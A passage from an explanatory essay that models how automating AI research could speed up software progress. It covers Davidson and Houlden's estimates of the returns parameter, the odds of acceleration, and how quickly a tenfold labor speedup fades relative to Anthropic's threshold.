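The first two adjustments nearly triple the estimate, and the others lower it to slightly below where it started. Several of the adjustments are guesses, and a modest error in any one could move r to the other side of 1. Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate at first.

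It wouldn't do so forever, because software can't improve without limit. They guess that the limit is six to 16 years of ordinary AI progress beyond the point of full automation. In the full model, r falls steadily as software approaches the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 about a sixth of the way there, counted in doublings.

With these middle values and a limit ten years' worth of progress away, software doubles about 25 times in the first year. Software progress peaks at about nine times the old pace and falls to about twice the old pace by the end of the year. Davidson and Houlden assume that software used to contribute half of all AI progress, so the 25 doublings amount to about three years of overall AI progress.

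When they let all the values vary, they estimated about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of progress within one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

Some people have expected more and others less. Davidson and Houlden mention that Erdil and his colleague Barnett doubted such a process would improve algorithms more than tenfold. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of the process going faster than AI 2027's central forecast at about 20 percent.

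The model sets ρ to 0, which means labor can make up for scarce compute as it does in Greenblatt's rule. If ρ is −0.4, research can speed up at most about sixfold, however many AI researchers there are, and it then slows down as discoveries get harder. The model also leaves out pauses for people to check that new systems are safe. But it assumes that the number of chips stops growing, which makes progress look slower than it probably would be.

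### How long a tenfold speedup of labor lasts

With the same numbers, if AI speeds up labor tenfold but doesn't get any better at research after that, the speedup shrinks. As Cotra argued, this happens because the company uses up the easy discoveries sooner while its staff and chips grow only at their usual rate.

The table shows this for a company that keeps the same AI, with r set to 1.2. The first row uses the earlier example of researchers who spent half their time coding.

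| What goes ten times faster | Research speedup at first | Research speedup after a year | The most it ever brings software forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 years |
| All research labor | 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 years |

For research labor, the last figure would be 0.6 years with an r of 0.4 and 5.5 years with an r of 3.6. If software contributes half of AI progress, AI as a whole would get about half as far ahead in each case.

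There is a strong case for calling a tenfold speedup of programming mild. It would speed up AI progress by a factor of at most about 1.6 even at the start, which is below Anthropic's threshold, and its effect on the economy would be a few percent. The speedup also can't compound much, because once programming is ten times faster, it takes up so little of researchers' time that further speedups hardly help. It would be a large change for software engineers, who might need to learn quite different skills.

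A tenfold speedup of all research labor is harder to judge. At first it makes AI progress about 2.7 times as fast, enough to pass Anthropic's threshold if it lasts. In the table, more than half of the research speedup is gone after a year, which supports calling the change mild. But the table assumes that the company gets no additional help from its new models, even though they are improving more than twice as fast as before. That is unlikely, since the help Anthropic's staff reported getting from AI grew quickly during 2026.

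With the same chips and staff, research slows down unless each doubling of software adds enough AI labor to make research at least 19 percent faster. Fully automated research barely reaches 19 percent with the middle values. If people still do part of the work, each doubling adds less labor. For example, if a doubling raises research labor only 1.5-fold, research gets 13 percent faster, and the speedup fades unless the company also adds chips or staff. A tenfold speedup of labor is therefore more likely to last if AI does nearly all of the research than if it is a very good assistant. thezvi takes METR's failure to find strong diminishing returns at Anthropic as a sign that the acceleration could continue.

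A tenfold speedup in AI progress that lasts a year is large by every standard that concerns AI itself. It would bring five times the progress that Anthropic's threshold requires, and it would leave companies and governments about five weeks to test and respond to what used to be a year of progress. The speedup couldn't last long without more chips. If software is six to 16 years from its limit at the old pace, a company moving ten times faster would reach that limit in seven to 19 months.

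Only the economic effects could plausibly be mild, and mainly in the short run. For example, a hospital that takes four years to introduce a new system would still be installing one from before the speedup began, even if far better ones were available by then.
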